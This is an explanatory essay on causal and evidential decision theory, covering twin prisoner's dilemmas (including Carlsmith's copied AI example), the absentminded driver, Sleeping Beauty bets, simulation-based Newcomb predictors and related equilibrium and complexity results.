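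An advantage of the physical reading is that people could test it. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, you could find agents similar to yourself in the same decision problem, assign them acts at random from outside, and record what they receive. If you assigned one twin's act this way, the other twin's act would not change. Nobody knows how to run the corresponding experiment for logical causation, which would require finding out what would happen if the same code compiled differently everywhere.

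But an experiment of this kind shows only what happens when an outsider interferes with one machine, not that making a choice is like interfering with one machine. An experimenter could also make an equally physical change to the original program before anyone copied it, and both twins would then behave differently. A causal decision theorist will naturally say that the agent's choice happens later, inside one machine. That is sensible, but it already assumes that the agent is in one machine only.

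MacDermott and colleagues find that EDT recommends cooperating on both graphs, so it doesn't require a decision between them. They also suggest that evidentialists don't need to decide whether they are choosing for themselves here and now or for all agents like them in similar situations, because evidence about one is evidence about the other.

### Carlsmith's twins and Soares's reply

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, seems to enjoy the idea of acting in two places. His narrator crosses a plain and comes to what looks like a giant mirror, but feels flesh when he pushes his hand against it. He infers that the universe is symmetric and fully deterministic, and wonders whether he has twice the power he seemed to have before.

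The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar case as his main argument against CDT. In it, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, put it far away, and show both of you identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard and markers. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. CDT recommends taking the thousand, because your choice has no causal effect on what the copy sends. Carlsmith finds this crazy because, unless a computer malfunctions, the copy will do whatever you do. If you want a sentence to appear on the copy's whiteboard, you only have to write it on yours. You could not make the whiteboards differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars to do so.

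Carlsmith also objects to the numbers in the causal calculation. Suppose you are initially 99% sure that the copy will take the thousand. CDT then values sending the million at $10,000 and taking the thousand at $11,000. But you know that if you send the million you will receive a million, so you should not expect $10,000. He adds that nobody in this story is rewarding irrational people, as two-boxers claim happens in Newcomb's problem. The argument also does not depend on wishing you had committed yourself earlier, since it works equally well before or after the copying.

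One reader objected that only one of the two matching outcomes is possible, because the copied program already determines which one. If both twins have defected, supposing that you cooperated contradicts the program, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that your twin would still have defected. This is a fair objection to an argument from logical necessity alone, but it is weaker against the evidential version. Before you choose, you don't know which program you are, so you can give some probability to both of you cooperating, some to both of you defecting, and none to the mixed outcomes.

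Carlsmith argues that admitting you might be the copy doesn't, in general, lead a causal decision theorist to cooperate. His twins care only about themselves, so CDT tells you to defect whichever one you are, as the calculation with "my payoff" showed. And sometimes you know that you are not the copy, because one twin has a blue hat and the other a red one, or because the authorities have changed the copy's values so that he wants paperclips while you want flourishing utopias. Carlsmith thinks you should still cooperate in these cases if your choices remain closely enough correlated and you both gain enough from mutual cooperation. He concedes that the sense of controlling the copy is strongest when the copy does whatever you do, however arbitrary.

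Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, replied that Carlsmith makes the case sound stranger than it is by letting "you" refer to one particular body. Soares agrees that the twins should cooperate, but he identifies a person with a pattern rather than a body. If two physical copies are in identical rooms and make identical observations, he thinks someone who knew every physical fact about them would have nothing left to learn about which one is you. On his view, when you raise your arm, two arms go up because you are in two places, not because you are strangely influencing somebody else.

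If Soares is right, then as long as the rooms are identical, there is no fact about which twin is you for the credence *q* to be about. But this alone doesn't imply that CDT should treat both moves as one act. One could instead conclude that CDT gives no definite advice. The argument that you control both moves also needs Soares's positive claim that you are wherever the pattern is.

Soares distinguishes the whole person from the smaller part that makes a particular decision. Suppose he and Carlsmith play a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but a hunter who goes alone gets nothing. Both might do the same simple calculation and make the same choice. Soares would say that the shared calculation controls what both players do, and that neither player controls the other. If they had to draw something to make a child laugh, their drawings would differ, because the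 decision would depend on much more of each person.

Carlsmith answered that if a squid-like person ten light-years away ran his decision algorithm, he would still feel as though he was controlling something other than himself. But he found Soares's way of talking coherent and suspected that they would soon be arguing about wording. Soares granted that the disagreement might be about the definition of "you", although he thinks his definition is the right one. The definition matters more for CDT than for either of them, because they agree about what the twins should do, whereas a causal agent's choice can depend on which definition it uses.

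### Separate bodies, separate causes

A causal decision theorist can answer that you and your copy are separate causes because you run on separate computers. Each decision takes place in one computer and determines what that player sends. If somebody cut the power to yours halfway through, the copy would still finish deliberating and choose. If both of you stole a car, a court would charge each of you with one theft. Your choices match because the authorities gave both machines the same program, which is an ordinary common cause. Two good clocks likewise strike noon together without either making the other strike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general principle behind this answer, which is that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

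Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, applies this view to Twinky and her clone, who have been arrested. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. Although Schwarz admits that twins who stay silent do better, he thinks Twinky should confess, because confessing saves her a year if the clone stays silent and five if the clone confesses.

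Soares also objects that a causal agent reasons about an impossible situation when it imagines defecting while its twin cooperates. Schwarz rejects a similar charge about Newcomb's problem. When we ask what would happen if you took one box, he says, we imagine that your decision procedure outputs one-boxing, which is possible. A causal decision theorist can treat the twins in the same way, by imagining that your computer produces a different output while the other computer does what it actually does. A fault can make two computers with the same program produce different outputs, so this is possible even if you are certain that it won't happen. Carlsmith would ask why you should care about the payoff in a situation that you know won't occur. The causalist replies that this payoff shows what your own choice contributes, which is what you are deciding about.

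Another way to get agents to cooperate with their copies is to keep CDT and change what the agents care about. Schwarz points out that if Twinky cared about her clone's sentence as much as her own, staying silent would become the dominant option. With his prison terms, though, silence would only tie with confessing if the clone confessed, since the two sentences would total ten years either way. With payoffs of 3, 2, 5 and 0, an agent that gives the copy's payoff a weight *w* relative to its own gains 3w − 2 by cooperating, so it cooperates if *w* exceeds 2/3. This is a practical suggestion for designing agents, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith, who stipulates that the twins are selfish.

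The causalist can describe the payoffs without the word "you". For each of the two computers, the output "defect" earns the player in that room 2 more than "cooperate" would, whatever the other computer does. Soares can accept this statement, because it includes no claim about who is choosing. To advise defecting, the causalist must add that an agent deliberating in one room chooses only the output of that room's computer, but Soares denies this.

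## The absentminded driver: one decision made at two places

A decision can also recur within a single life, if the person forgets having made it. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man who sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must take the highway and leave it at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. But the exits look the same, and he is too absentminded to remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't tell which exit he has reached.

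Suppose first that he can't randomise. If he plans to turn off, he will do so at the first exit and get 0, so he plans to continue, which gets him to the motel and 1. When he reaches an exit, given his plan, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off is worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2 and continuing is worth 1. He now wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing that he didn't already expect in the bar and his preferences are the same. But if he would turn off here, he would have turned off at the first exit too. So this must be the first exit, and he should continue.

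A causal decision theorist would say that neither plan is ratifiable. A plan is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it, but this driver has such a reason whichever plan he expects to follow.

Randomising helps. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

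4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each exit has an expected payoff of 1.25. The ex ante optimal policy, the one he would choose in the bar, is p = 2/3, which yields 4/3.

### What CDT needs in order to agree

At an exit, a driver using CDT considers what would happen if he acted differently there, taking his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to follow the optimal policy. If he is at the first exit, turning off gets him 0, while continuing takes him to the second, where he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, for an expected value of 2. If he is at the second exit, turning off gets him 4 and continuing gets him 1. Continuing therefore gains him 2 at the first exit but loses him 3 at the second, so he can't apply CDT until he has a credence for being at each exit.

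The thirding rule makes each credence proportional to how often he expects to be in that place. Over 300 trips he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so his credences are 3/5 and 2/5. Continuing then gains

3/5 · 2 − 2/5 · 3 = 0

For a driver who expects to continue with probability *p*, the expected gain from continuing rather than exiting is (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*), which is positive when *p* is below 2/3 and negative when it is above. At 2/3 he is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon a policy that mixes the two acts. The optimal policy, continuing with probability 2/3, is therefore the only ratifiable one.

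Halving starts from whole trips and divides each trip's probability equally among the exits he reaches on it. One trip in three ends at the first exit. The other two-thirds of the probability belongs to trips that include both exits, so each exit gets 1/3 from them. His credences are now 2/3 and 1/3, and continuing gains 2/3 · 2 − 1/3 · 3 = 1/3. He wants to continue more often than he planned. In general the gain is

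(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) − 3p/2 = 4 − 6.5p + 1.5p²

which is zero at about p = 0.74. That policy is worth 1.32 in the bar, so the halver loses less than 0.02 by following it.

Piccione and Rubinstein adopt thirding because it matches long-run frequencies, but they also find halving reasonable and don't claim to know which is right. In a response to them, Grove and Halpern pointed out an odd consequence of thirding. In the bar, the driver values the trip at 4/3. At an exit, he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, with the whole trip ahead of him, worth 4/3, and 2/5 to being at the second, where his policy is worth 2. He therefore values his prospects at 8/5. He would now refuse an offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip, although he would have thought it fair in the bar and knew then that he would reach an exit. Halving over whole trips leaves the value at 4/3. A causal driver who follows thirding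 therefore acts as he planned, but he values his prospects differently than when he made the plan.

### When the choice covers both exits

Now suppose the driver thinks that whatever probability he settles on here will also apply at the other exit, because he will reason there in the same way. If he is at the first exit, choosing *p* is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he has already passed the first, and choosing *p* is worth 4 − 3p. With credence α in being at the first exit, the total is

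α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

At the thirding credence of 3/5, his expected payoff is greatest at p = 1/3, so a driver who left the bar intending to continue two times in three would now want to continue one time in three. The only policy he would stick to is p = 4/9, which is worth 32/27, or about 1.19. He would do better by tossing a coin at each intersection.

That calculation, which Piccione and Rubinstein give without calling it evidential, holds α fixed while *p* varies. A thoroughgoing evidential driver wouldn't do that, since a high *p* is also evidence that he has already passed the first exit. If he recalculates his thirding credences for every *p* he considers, the value becomes

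2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p)

which is greatest at about p = 0.53. This is better than 4/9 but still too low. The trouble is that he counts the longer trips twice. Thirding gives them extra weight because they contain two decisions, and he then credits each of those decisions with the result of both.

Halving removes the double counting. The driver divides each trip's probability between its exits, but the trip's payoff doesn't depend on which exit he is at now, so the pieces add up to the trip's original probability. The value is 4p − 3p² again, and he continues with probability 2/3. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues pair EDT with a rule of this kind, which they call generalised double halving.

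| How the driver reasons at an exit | Credences | Policy he would keep (p) | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, choice changes this exit only | Thirding | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT, choice changes this exit only | Halving | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT, credences held fixed | Thirding | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| EDT, credences held fixed | Halving | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| EDT, recalculated for each p | Thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |
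| EDT, recalculated for each p over whole trips | Halving | 0.67 | 1.33 |

So EDT, like CDT, can go wrong here through a bad choice of rule. But it can avoid the question of location by using the probability of each whole trip given the policy. Similarly, an evidential agent in the button problem needed to know how often each button went down when it chose to press, not which button was its own. A causal driver cannot avoid the question this way as long as his act is what he does at one exit.

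### Does he control one exit or both?

The causalist's answer to the exact copies was that they have separate bodies, but people disagree about how much of his behaviour the driver controls even though he has only one body. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997), a reply to a set of papers on the example, sorts the responses partly by this question. Aumann, Hart and Perry hold that the driver can determine his action only at the exit where he is, and that controlling the other would take wizardry. Gilboa treats the driver as two agents who take each other's behaviour as given and are equally likely to face the first exit. Both approaches support p = 2/3. Lipman describes the alternative, in which the driver assumes that the policy he picks will apply now and at any later exit, which leads to p = 4/9.

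Piccione and Rubinstein don't think either assumption is necessary. Against Gilboa, they point out that his two agents have another equilibrium, in which one always turns off and the other always continues. This equilibrium yields 4 or 0, depending on which agent comes first, and the average of 2 is more than any actual driver could achieve. Against Aumann and colleagues, they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that his change of mind is a single event and isn't evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances a few miles on.

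A causal driver could accept that his present choice is evidence of what he does at the other exit, and reply that evidence isn't control. But the causal reading is less clear here than it was for the twins, because what the driver does now can affect what he does later. The story rules out notes and other memory aids, but it doesn't obviously rule out a resolution that survives in his habits after he has forgotten making it. If a resolution can do that, a causal driver who uses thirding also arrives at 4/9, without appealing to what his choice indicates. In the general formula, A_h then includes his behaviour at both exits if he is at the first, and only his behaviour there if he is at the second. So CDT with thirding recommends 4/9 if a present decision affects what he does at the next exit and 2/3 if it doesn't, and the layout of the road doesn't determine which is the case.

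One could avoid the problem by deciding everything beforehand. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, define an equilibrium for forgetful players who choose their strategies before the game and are committed to them. Piccione and Rubinstein also regard commitment to the ex ante optimal policy as obviously the right rule of behaviour. Committing in advance is good advice for someone in the bar, but a driver who never stopped there still has to decide what to do at the exit.

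### Bets against the wrong pairing

Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a general method for trying to determine which credences about self-location are correct. One turns the problem into a decision, works out what each candidate belief recommends, and judges whether that recommendation is reasonable. A special case is the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss.

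Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet of this sort against halving. Their example amounts to the Sleeping Beauty problem. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent wakes and makes a decision once. If it lands tails, she does so twice, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. A halver gives heads a probability of 1/2 each time she wakes. Each time, she is offered a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. Considered alone, the bet is worth $0.55 − $0.50 = $0.05 to her, so she accepts. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so her expected loss over the whole experiment is 45 cents.

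A side bet turns this into a certain loss. The bet, offered before the toss, pays her $1.60 if tails and costs her $1.50 if heads, so its expected value is also 5 cents. If she accepts every bet that looks favourable, she loses 40 cents whichever way the coin lands. Foreseeing this doesn't help her, because turning down the side bet would not stop her from accepting the others.

The agent goes wrong here both by halving and by evaluating each bet as though accepting it had no bearing on the other. An evidential halver knows that if she accepts once she accepts every time, so she values the bet at 0.55 − 1.00 and refuses. A causal thirder also refuses, because she gives tails a probability of 2/3.

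The evidential thirder has the opposite problem. She will accept a bet that loses $3 on heads and wins $1 on tails. She values accepting at 1/3 · (−3) + 2/3 · 2, a gain of 33 cents, because she expects to collect twice if the coin landed tails. But the policy of accepting loses 50 cents on average. If, before the toss, she also accepted a bet that wins $2.60 on heads and loses $2.50 on tails, she loses a total of 40 cents on heads and 50 cents on tails.

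The bets therefore count against two combinations, CDT with halving and EDT with thirding. We can't use them to decide between halving and thirding unless we have already chosen a decision theory. Someone convinced of thirding on other grounds, such as the frequencies, could use the same bets to argue against EDT.

### Why thirding suits CDT

The match between thirding and the optimal policy isn't specific to the driver's payoffs. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates a general result that Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2022. The result covers problems in which one policy governs every decision point and the agent can't tell the points apart, so the agents at those points are in effect exact copies. In these problems, a policy is ratifiable under CDT with thirding if and only if ex ante utility changes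 at a zero or negative rate as probability shifts towards any action.

To see why, let the driver raise *p* from 2/3 by a tiny amount ε. He reaches the first exit on every trip, and continuing more often there gains 2ε. He reaches the second on two trips in three, and continuing more often there loses 3ε each time, or 2ε averaged over all trips, so the two effects cancel. The only remaining effect comes from the chance, of order ε², that the change alters his behaviour at both exits on the same trip. The exact value of the new policy is 4/3 − 3ε².

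A causal driver looks at one exit at a time, so his calculation includes the gain at each exit but leaves out that last term. Thirding weights each gain by how often he is at that exit and divides by the expected number of decisions, which is 5/3 at the optimal policy. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign, so with thirding the causal driver wants to continue more often exactly when a small increase in *p* would improve the plan. Likewise, for the twins who both cared about twin 1, averaging the effects of the two moves gave the same verdict as adding them. Halving's weights aren't proportional to how often he is at each exit, so its result can have the wrong sign.

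It follows that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable, as Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved. If some small shift improved a policy at a positive rate, the policy wouldn't be optimal.

The converse fails, because a ratifiable policy can still be poor. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The driver should always continue. But if he expects always to turn off, he knows that he is at the first exit, and that if he continued he would turn off at the second and get 0. Turning off now is better, so always turning off is ratifiable, although it gets him half of what he could have. The plan's value is 1 − p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 1/4. Since the curve is flat there, the worst available policy is also ratifiable.

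CDT with thirding thus permits, but does not require, the driver to follow the best policy. To choose among ratifiable policies, he must do something else, such as compare their values from the bar. An evidential driver who evaluates whole trips already makes that comparison. The theorem also assumes that the copies are exact. Cooper and colleagues ask how far it extends to imperfect copies and to predictors.

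### Several decisions and several players

Policies of this kind are equilibria among the agent's own decision points. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies them in problems with any number of different situations and players. In an EDT equilibrium, no player gains by changing what they do in a situation every time they meet it, while in a CDT equilibrium, no player gains by changing it on a single occasion. Every optimal policy of a lone agent is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium.

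Neither inclusion holds in reverse. Suppose a highway has three exits, and turning off at the third is worth 6 while every other outcome is worth 0. Always turning off is a CDT equilibrium, because a driver who continued once would turn off at the second exit and still get 0. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because continuing with probability 1/2 at every exit is worth 0.75.

EDT loses this advantage when the agent faces two situations that she can tell apart. Suppose she chooses left or right, then chooses again after forgetting her first choice. Going right both times pays 2, going left both times pays 1, and a mismatch pays 0. If she expects to go left in one situation, she should go left in the other, so going left twice is an equilibrium under both theories. This would hold even if going right twice paid a million. The result depends on the assumption that her choice in one situation is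 no evidence about her choice in the other. An evidentialist who thinks she reasons alike in both could reject that assumption, but she would need a view about how the two choices correlate.

A lone agent always has at least one equilibrium of each kind, because an optimal policy exists. With several players, EDT equilibria can fail to exist, while Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that every finite game has equilibria of the one-occasion-at-a-time kind. The example of failure in *Imperfect-Recall Games* is a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter chooses a side twice, can't tell the two occasions apart, and succeeds only if her choices match. If she randomises, her choices often don't match, so she would rather commit to one side, but then the goalkeeper will dive that way.

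CDT equilibria are also easier to compute. For a lone agent, finding one to within a modest margin of error takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper proves the same for EDT equilibria only when the number of actions per situation is bounded, and a general method of this speed would overturn a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. With several players, finding a CDT equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. Under standard assumptions, even deciding whether an EDT equilibrium exists is harder. This is partly because the value of a one-off change is linear in the probabilities, so one can check each action separately. When a change applies on every occasion, its effects multiply together, so one has to search through all the mixtures.

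*Imperfect-Recall Games* ends with the question of whether CDT is therefore better suited to agents with limited computing power. It might be, if any equilibrium will do. But CDT equilibria are easier to find partly because the standard is lower, and a driver who turns off at the first of three exits meets that standard. Even for a lone agent, deciding to within a small margin of error whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-complete, meaning as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. Complexity theorists believe the exact version is harder still. A causal agent that wanted the best ratifiable policy, rather than just any ratifiable policy, would face that problem too.

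## Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates the agent

Like the absentminded driver, who has to act without knowing which exit he has reached, someone facing Newcomb's boxes may not know which situation she is in. If the predictor is almost never wrong, perhaps it runs a detailed simulation of the person and watches what the simulation chooses. The statistician Radford Neal explained what follows from this in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). According to functionalists, whether something has a mind depends on how it works and not on what it is made of, so the simulation is conscious. A person deliberating in front of the boxes then can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, the predictor has not yet filled the opaque box, and her choice will cause the predictor to put the million in or leave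 it out.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar suggestion in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), as did Jessica Taylor in 2016. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson calls the prediction problem "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can solve it reliably must already have a copy of you. Lewis had thought that making a replica was the best way to predict someone. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others didn't notice that the person deciding might be the replica.

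Let *s* be your credence that you are the simulation. If you are, taking one box is better by $1,000,000, and if you aren't, it is worse by $1,000. The causal advantage of taking one box is therefore

1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s)

which is positive when *s* exceeds 1/1001. CDT recommends taking both boxes only if you are more than 99.9% sure that you are real. If you think the two possibilities equally likely, taking one box is better by $499,500.

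A reader of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post that defends this reasoning, objected that it involves backward causation. The reply was that you may be acting before the predictor does, in which case your choice affects only what comes later. In the general formula, A_h is now an event inside the predictor's computer under some hypotheses and the movement of a hand under others, but never both under the same hypothesis.

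Neal admits that this may no longer be Newcomb's problem, since participants are supposed to know that the predictor has already finished. But he thinks near-perfect prediction is impossible without such a simulation, so anyone who rejects the case for this reason must also give up the assumption of a near-perfect predictor.

### Caring about someone else's money

The calculation assumes that the simulation wants the real participant to be rich. The simulation will get nothing, and the predictor will probably switch it off. If you would care only about your own payoff even as the simulation, then only the case where you are real affects what CDT recommends, and it recommends taking both boxes. For the same reason, Carlsmith's selfish twins still defect when they don't know which twin they are.

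Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation to be indifferent to the real participant, since its thoughts are almost the same as hers and it is never sure that it isn't her. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future. A causalist could answer that most people care more about themselves in old age than about a stranger who resembles them, so concern doesn't depend only on resemblance.

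The original payoffs make this dispute less important, because you need very little sympathy for the real participant to favor taking one box. Suppose that, as the simulation, you would value each dollar the real participant receives at *w* dollars. If you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, you should take one box when *w* exceeds 1/1000. But if the opaque box could hold only $2,000, *w* would have to exceed 1/2.

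### A predictor who is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this approach works for other predictors. They begin with a predictor who fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if the agent takes both. Judged in advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000.

One possible explanation of the predictor's accuracy is that she tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes just that box. The agent therefore decides once after heads and twice after tails, once in the simulation and once in reality, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Halfers assign 1/2 to each outcome of the toss and split the 1/2 for tails equally between being the simulation and being the real agent,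 so their credence in being simulated is 1/4. Thirders assign equal credence to all three possibilities, so theirs is 1/3.

A predictor can have the same accuracy for a different reason. Neal mentions one whose simulation is excellent but whose careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the assistant errs one time in four, the box is again full with probability 0.75 or 0.25. There is now always exactly one simulation, so both rules give a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, but the simulation's choice changes the probability of a full box by only 0.5.

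| How the predictor works | Credence in being simulated | Causal advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates after tails only (halving) | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Simulates after tails only (thirding) | 1/3 | $332,667 |
| Always simulates, with a careless assistant | 1/2 | $249,500 |

CDT recommends one-boxing in every row. With thirding, the advantage multiplied by the expected number of decisions (1.5 in the coin story and 2 in the other) equals the $499,000 difference between the two policies in both stories.

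Halving can give the wrong answer if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Suppose she simulates you with probability *t* and otherwise guesses, so that she is right with probability (1 + *t*)/2. With thirding, the odds that you are simulated are *t* to 1, so CDT recommends one-boxing when *t* exceeds 1/1000, or when her accuracy exceeds 50.05%. EDT has the same threshold. With halving, the odds are *t* to 2 − *t*, so CDT recommends one-boxing only when her accuracy exceeds about 50.1%.

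### Polls of simulated agents

To state the problem generally, Cooper and colleagues define a *dependant* as a part of the agent's environment, possibly another agent, whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. This dependence need not be causal. A *dependence function* F gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. In the last example, if the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability F(p) = 1/4 + p/2.

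They then ask whether some rule for self-locating beliefs always makes the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable for a causal agent. They judge policies evidentially, by expected utility conditional on the agent having the policy, because otherwise the answer could depend on when the agent makes its plan. For example, if the predictor used the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent planning at any later time would still choose to take both boxes.

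Their simplest method replaces each dependant with a poll. The dependant runs some number of simulations, each independently drawing an action from the agent's policy, and then responds to the results by a fixed rule. Everyone who acts is now an exact copy of the agent, so the theorem about thirding from the driver's problem applies.

A poll can reproduce a dependence function only if the probability of each response is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions, with no negative coefficients. This is because the probability of a sequence of results is a product such as p · p · (1 − p), and the rule gives each sequence some non-negative chance of leading to each response. Cooper and colleagues prove the converse, that every dependence function of this kind has a poll that reproduces it.

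A predictor that decides by running finitely many simulations of the agent cannot fill the box with probability F(p) = 4p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability that the agent takes only one box. If *p* is 0, every simulation takes both boxes and the box must be empty, so the predictor's rule must leave it empty whenever every simulation takes both. If *p* is 1/2, the box must be full for certain, but there is still some chance that every simulation takes both, and the rule would then leave the box empty.

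Even when a poll works, it may not lead the agent to the million. Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and fills the box if at least two of them take one box. You are then real with probability 1/4. If you are a simulation, your choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The causal advantage of taking one box is

¾ · 2p(1 − p) · 1,000,000 − ¼ · 1,000

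This is zero when *p* is about 0.99983, which is the best policy and is worth eight cents more than a million dollars. But the formula gives −$250 when *p* is 0 or 1. If you expect always to take one box, the other simulations will get the box filled without your vote, so you would rather take both. If you expect always to take both, your vote can't change the result, so you have no reason to change your mind. Always taking both boxes is therefore ratifiable, although it gets you only $1,000.

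### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues apply the method to twins who reason very similarly, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3, 0, 5 and 2). Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and decides twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

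F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This would happen if, each time she woke, Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation.

If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her vote decides the majority with probability 2p(1 − p), and in that case it raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that occasion by 2/3. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p), and the real Dorothea then gains 3. Compared with defecting, cooperating is therefore worth

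(6/7) · 3 · (2/3) · 2p(1 − p) · F(p) − (1/7) · 2

which is zero when *p* is about 0.36 or 0.88. At both ends of the range it is −2/7, so always defecting is ratifiable and always cooperating is not. From the outside, a policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², since Theodora has to cooperate twice.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Ratifiable? | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | Yes | 1.68 |
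| about 0.88 | Yes | 2.19 |
| 1 | No | 2.08 |

The best and worst policies are both ratifiable, but the worst, cooperating 36% of the time, is unstable. If Dorothea expects to cooperate slightly more often than that, cooperating looks better to her, and if she expects to cooperate slightly less often, defecting does. Always defecting is stable, so a causal Dorothea who starts out expecting to defect will keep expecting to. An evidential Dorothea who compares whole policies chooses to cooperate with probability 0.88, without asking whether she is a simulation.

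### Beliefs without a poll

In another version of the story, Theodora's chance of cooperating each time is the square root of 0.8*p* + 0.1. This isn't a polynomial, so no poll reproduces it exactly, but a large poll comes close. Theodora could run many simulations, find the fraction that cooperate, and apply the square-root formula to that fraction instead of *p*. Cooper and colleagues show that, for any continuous dependence function, the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original as the number of simulations grows.

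This result has two awkward features. With *N* simulations each time Theodora wakes, Dorothea has a credence of only 1/(2N + 1) that she controls her own move, so adding simulations to make the approximation more accurate also makes her surer that she doesn't. Approximations can also contain tiny ripples, and each ripple adds policies that are ratifiable only because the curve is flat there. Suitably chosen ripples can make many bad policies the limit of ratifiable ones, whereas the best policies are limits of ratifiable ones whichever approximations one uses.

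*Generalised Generalised Thirding*, which Cooper and colleagues propose for differentiable dependence functions, avoids polls altogether. It uses only the way a dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy. If the agent shifts its policy slightly towards an action *a*, the dependant's policy shifts towards some response τ(a), at ρ times the rate. For a small step ε from the current policy π towards *a*,

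F(π + ε(a − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ(τ(a) − F(π))

The agent's credence that it is deciding at a particular point is proportional to ρ multiplied by the number of times it expects the dependant to be there. If the agent is at that point, it treats doing *a* as making the dependant do τ(a). With these beliefs, the theorem about exact copies holds for these dependants too, so every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable.

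For the predictor who is right three times in four, we can set ρ to 1 and have her fill the box with probability 0.75 if you take one box and 0.25 if you take both. Your credence that your choice is the predictor's is then 1/2, as in the story about the careless assistant. If we set ρ to 2 instead, that credence rises to 2/3, and your choice changes the probability of a full box by 0.25 rather than 0.5. The advantage of one-boxing falls to about $166,333, but it is still the better choice.

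### The poisoned wine

These methods all require the dependence function to be continuous. Cooper and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when it isn't. Someone gives you a bottle of wine, which a predictor poisoned the day before if she foresaw any chance that you would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink, because under any other policy the wine is certainly poisoned.

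Suppose you expect not to drink the wine. Then you can be sure it is safe, so if you are the real agent, drinking it would gain you 1. If you are the predictor's simulation, your choice may determine whether she adds the poison, but this makes no difference because the real agent won't drink. So CDT recommends drinking if you give any credence to being the real agent.

No reasonable change to your self-locating beliefs would fix this. The proof covers any rule for such beliefs under which you give some credence to being an exact copy of the agent if one might exist, treat your choice as making that copy's choice more likely, and give no credence to situations that can't arise under the policy you expect to follow. Every such rule fails in the wine problem.

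The driver could safely ignore the chance that a small shift in his policy would change what he did at both exits. Here, raising your probability of drinking from 0 to ε makes the predictor certain to poison the wine. You then drink poison with probability ε, which is too large to ignore. A causal agent misses this risk because it considers only one change at a time.

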